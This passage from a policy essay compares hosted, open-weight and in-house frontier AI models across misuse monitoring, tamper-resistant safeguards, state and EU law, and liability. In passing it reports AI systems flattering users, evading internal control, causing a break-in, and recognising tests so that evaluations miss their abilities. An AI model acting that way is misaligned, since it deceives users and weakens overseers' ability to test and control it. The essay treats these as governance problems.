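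| Independent researchers | They can question the model on the developer's terms | They can open the model up and test it as they like | They see the model only if the company invites them |
| Injured people | They can ask a court to order disclosure of the logs | They may never learn which model caused the harm | They may not know that an AI model caused the harm |

### How hosts deal with misuse

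In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. It closed the accounts, built a filter to catch similar attacks and passed technical details to the authorities. In September it noticed that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, closing accounts as it found them and warning the organisations affected. A warning like that could have saved the accounting firm its $5 million if Z.ai had hosted the model and caught the thief early enough.

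OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive accounts since February 2024. But account checks don't keep everyone out. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, including Moonshot, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. Monitoring also misses some misuse, and companies report only what they catch and choose to describe.

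A host can also correct its own mistakes quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

Hosts' reports are also useful to open-weight developers. Tse and colleagues suggest that a developer that can't see how people use its published model should study abuse of similar hosted models and assume that people misuse its own in the same ways. Oversight of released weights therefore depends partly on other companies continuing to host their models.

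### What outsiders gain from published weights

Interpretability researchers try to work out from a model's internal numbers how it arrives at its answers. Ramakrishnan notes that they generally can't do this through an API, because they need to inspect and change the weights. Downloadable weights also make tests easier to repeat. If two laboratories get different results from the same file, they can look for the mistake, but if they are testing a hosted model, the host may have changed it between tests.

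People who test hosted models also depend on the developers. According to Ramakrishnan, former employees of the leading companies founded many of the main independent testing groups and make up most of their staff. Some of these former employees may still own shares in the companies, and the groups need the companies' voluntary cooperation to get access. Publishing the weights removes the need for that cooperation, but not the staffing and financial ties. Downloadable models also trail the best hosted ones by several months, so researchers who rely on them may miss problems that appear first in stronger models.

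Downloadable weights also let users keep their data on their own machines and adapt a model to a language that the large developers neglect. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who reviewed the research with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries, think these benefits may outweigh the added risk when a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous.

Structured access can also include the weights. Ramakrishnan cites a report that OpenAI staff, with armed guards, took a model's weights to the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory in locked metal briefcases. A similar arrangement could let safety researchers examine a model as fully as a download would, although the developer would still decide whom to admit.

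### How well safeguards survive a download

Developers have tried to build safeguards that keep working after they publish the weights. The most promising method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, because nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never had. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times as effective against later tampering as defences added after training, though it may also remove useful abilities. OpenAI used some of these techniques for its gpt-oss models, and said even versions it had altered for harmful purposes did not reach its threshold for high capability.

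OpenAI's result is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the tests itself, on models weaker than its best. Tse and colleagues add that a model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that someone gives it later. They also find that current defences against tampering often fail, and that tests of those defences can overstate their strength. Filtering probably suits biology better than computer security, because a model that is good at repairing code will usually also be good at finding faults in it.

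Safety testing is also less useful when people can alter the model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that testing the original model reveals little about the versions other people make from it, and nobody has to test those versions before using them.

Websites that store models can take down harmful versions. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual users, though a determined person can usually find another copy.

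### Laws that expect an operator

California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three cover frontier developers and impose the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the laws apply to frontier developers based anywhere if people in those states can use their models. But only a handful of models currently exceed the laws' threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, so many open-weight models are probably exempt.

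The EU AI Act's strictest duties start at a lower threshold. Developers of models above it must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect those models from theft.

All of these duties fit a hosted service reasonably well. They fit the other two forms less evenly:

| Duty | Released weights | In-house use |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (all three states) | Applies, but is useful mainly for tests before release | Applies to large developers |
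| Publish a report on a new model (California and Illinois) | Applies by the day of publication | Doesn't apply until outsiders get access |
| Report critical incidents (all three states) | Applies, but the developer may never hear of them | Applies, and the developer has the evidence |
| Pay for an independent audit (Illinois) | Covers the developer's preparations but not other people's copies | Covers large developers' handling of internal risks |
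| Assess and reduce serious risks (EU) | Applies, mostly before release | Mostly doesn't apply to purely internal use |

The duty to publish a report on a new model suits released weights best. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) says that a developer must post the report before making the model available to third parties, and a public download makes it available just as an API does. In Illinois, the report must summarise the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Readers can then object, but if the developer posts the report on the day it publishes the weights, their objections will come too late to stop the release.

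Incident reporting works much less well. California gives large developers 15 days after discovering an incident to report it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. These deadlines have little effect if the developer never discovers the incident. California partly makes up for this by letting the public report incidents too (text of the law, published by Sidley Austin). The accounting firm's report wouldn't count, though, because California's law covers deaths, injuries, disasters costing more than $1 billion, and models that dangerously deceive their developers.

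Only Illinois requires independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says they will be annual from 2028. If an auditor finds in December that a developer skipped a test in January, a developer that hosts its model can still run the test and fix the model, but one that published the weights in January can only improve its testing for later releases. The auditor also checks whether the developer followed its own framework, so a developer that promised little in its framework can pass easily.

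The EU has tried harder to adapt its rules to released weights. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code of practice that helps developers comply with the AI Act acknowledges that they can't easily monitor misuse of open-weight models. It recommends that they concentrate on safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to the businesses that use the model. Developers who follow the code must also guard the weights of their most capable models against theft, but only until they publish them. Publishing the weights therefore removes a safeguard and saves developers the cost of maintaining it.

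Gomes identifies another gap in the EU's rules. Someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant, and regulators judge this largely by how much computing it took. Removing a model's safeguards is the most dangerous change but takes very little computing, so the person who does it is unlikely to have any duties under these rules. The original developer can't supervise that person either.

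These laws do little to help victims directly. According to Carahsoft, only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, so an injured person can't sue under it. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. A claimant might still use a published framework to argue that the developer broke its promises, which gives developers a reason to keep those promises vague.

### Keeping the strongest models in-house

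Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believe the two companies can safely release their strongest internal models. The sources said that these models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some would stop training new ones.

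These employees are worried about safety, and Mills doesn't mention lawsuits. The report shows that in-house use is a real option for the leading companies, but not that liability has made it one. Liability could still make the option more attractive. Suppose in-house use would speed up the hypothetical developer's research, a benefit worth 70 to it, and cause outsiders an expected harm of 15. Without liability, the developer would release the weights, because release is worth 90. If strict product liability covers hosting and release but not in-house use, and claimants can trace every loss, hosting is worth 60 and release 30. The developer then keeps the model to itself, because in-house use is still worth 70.

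This could be a bad result for everyone else. If outsiders gain 10 from hosting and nothing from in-house use, society gains 70 from hosting (80 + 10 − 20) and only 55 from in-house use (70 − 15). Extending strict liability to in-house harm would make in-house use worth 55 to the developer, so it would host again. But outsiders may have trouble tracing harm from a model they have never heard of. If they could trace only a tenth of it, in-house use would be worth 68.5 to the developer, which would still prefer it. A negligence rule would do better if courts considered the hosting careful, because hosting would then be worth 80 to the developer.

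Few companies would give up all their sales, so a company is more likely to host its weaker models and keep the strongest for itself. Mills reports that some people see a compromise in which companies use their strongest models to make products for science, mathematics and business. Customers would get the results but couldn't test the model that produced them.

Ramakrishnan says developers already use their best models to test and monitor other models and to speed up AI research, and might one day use them to trade on financial markets. The better a model is at such work, the more a company earns by using it without selling access.

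In-house use also puts outsiders at risk. According to Mills, unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, and Hugging Face could be harmed without being a customer. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may slow down or hold back. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

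In the United States, negligence law applies to a developer's in-house use of its models, and state reporting laws apply in part, but product liability doesn't. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use to the state's emergency services office. According to ZwillGen, the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about those risks. Illinois requires a large developer's safety framework to cover internal use, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and from 2028 an auditor will check whether the developer follows it.

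The introductory text of the EU's AI Act says that its duties for general-purpose models shouldn't apply when a model is used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. It's debatable whether a model that helps design the next commercial model is "essential" to a product.

### Power, privacy and traceability

In-house use concentrates power the most, since only one company benefits from the model's abilities and decides what to do with them. Hosting spreads the benefits more widely, but the host can still raise prices, change the model or cut off a customer. For many countries, the host is foreign. Gomes cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, with the chips needed for AI available in 30 of them. The United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power in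 2025, and China had about 15%.

A downloaded model gives countries without advanced AI chips some independence, since nobody can withdraw the copy. They still depend on a foreign developer for the next version, as Llama's users found when Meta released Muse Spark as a hosted model.

Privacy also favours released weights. The records that would help the accounting firm find the thief would also contain the medical questions, business plans and private worries of millions of innocent people. A host can reduce this problem by quickly deleting most conversations and keeping only those its filters flag, but it would then lose evidence of any misuse the filters missed. People who run a downloaded model don't have to trust a host with their conversations, which protects thieves as well as innocent users.

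Toh and Jain would make access and record-keeping depend on what a model can do. Anyone could download a weak model meant for learning and use it anonymously. Researchers and businesses that wanted a stronger model would have to register, and the checks would get stricter as models became more capable. The most powerful models would not be available for public download, and every use would leave a record that identified who was responsible. They want an independent body to assign models to these levels, since developers have an interest in choosing the most convenient level.

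The proposal applies surveillance where misuse would do the most harm, which is better than logging everyone or no one. As with the Senate bill, the top level would have to be defined by a fixed standard rather than by how close a model is to the best current one, and other countries would need to adopt that standard too.

Gomes warns that restricting downloads may drive people to sources with weaker oversight, such as foreign providers and unauthorised copies. He cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity managers, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their employers had banned. The survey supports the general point that people get around bans, but it is weaker evidence about released weights because it asked about public AI tools in general, many of which are hosted.

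Gomes's alternative is to put controls into the hardware. Special chips could verify and record large AI workloads, including those that use downloaded weights. This would restore some of the traceability lost when weights are released, but it would also give chip makers and cloud companies new power over users. It wouldn't affect the chips people already own, and Gomes recognises that it raises civil liberties problems.

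### What liability can't do alone

Lawsuits can compensate victims, which the reporting laws don't do, and can force a company to disclose documents it would never publish. Negligence law also gives a host a reason to watch for misuse and act on what it finds. All of this requires a claimant who can identify the developer and a developer that can pay, so liability works best against rich companies that host their models.

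Liability is worse at uncovering new dangers, because a company that investigates them creates evidence against itself. To reduce this problem, Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make a developer that loses a case pay extra damages if it had failed to look for the harm, failed to disclose it or hired no independent evaluators. They could also make directors and senior managers personally liable after a catastrophe if the company had hired no such evaluators, or had skipped a precaution that a comparable developer used and that would probably have prevented the harm.

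Personal liability would give managers a reason to care about losses larger than the company's assets. But these penalties all depend on someone winning a lawsuit, so they would have the least effect on released weights, where claimants often can't trace the harm. The rule about precautions is also ambiguous. If hosts check their users' identities, a court would have to decide whether a developer that publishes weights is "comparable" to them. If it is, publishing the weights could itself count as skipping a precaution.

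Ramakrishnan also describes a case in which liability makes a company more reckless. A developer that has already caused a ruinous loss may expect the court's award to bankrupt it. It then has little to lose from another accident and much to gain from a breakthrough that would let it pay the award, so it may rush ahead with a more dangerous model before the case ends. If it does this in-house, few outsiders will notice.

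He concludes that liability can't be the main way to govern the most dangerous models, and that the law should require developers to investigate and reduce risks before anyone gets hurt. The argument is especially strong for released weights, because regulators can't recall them.

Tse and colleagues offer a possible basis for such rules. They divide models into three groups by how much harm the worst altered version could do. A developer can publish the first group freely, should restrict or stage access to the second, and should hold back the third. They would set a lower danger threshold for released weights than for hosted models, because safeguards may not last. But the framework is voluntary, and each developer would classify its own models. Z.ai, which helped write it, has published a model that can write working attacks on Firefox.

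An independent check would face two problems that Bengio and colleagues describe. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a test may miss what they can do. Evaluators also often ask how much risk a release adds to that of existing models, and many small additions can become a large one. Ten releases that each raised the chance of a serious attack by 5% would together raise it by 63%.

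There are good arguments against strict pre-release rules. Toh and Jain cite a 2024 US government report that found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring them instead. Models have become much more capable since then, so that finding is weak support for holding off on restrictions now. Gomes's objection that one country can't contain models published in others is harder to answer. A national rule would still govern domestic developers and local companies that offer foreign models, but it would put those developers at some disadvantage.

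If tests were compulsory only before release, a developer could avoid them by keeping its model in-house. Requiring tests once a model reached a set level of capability, and before the company's own staff used it widely, would remove that reason to keep it in-house.
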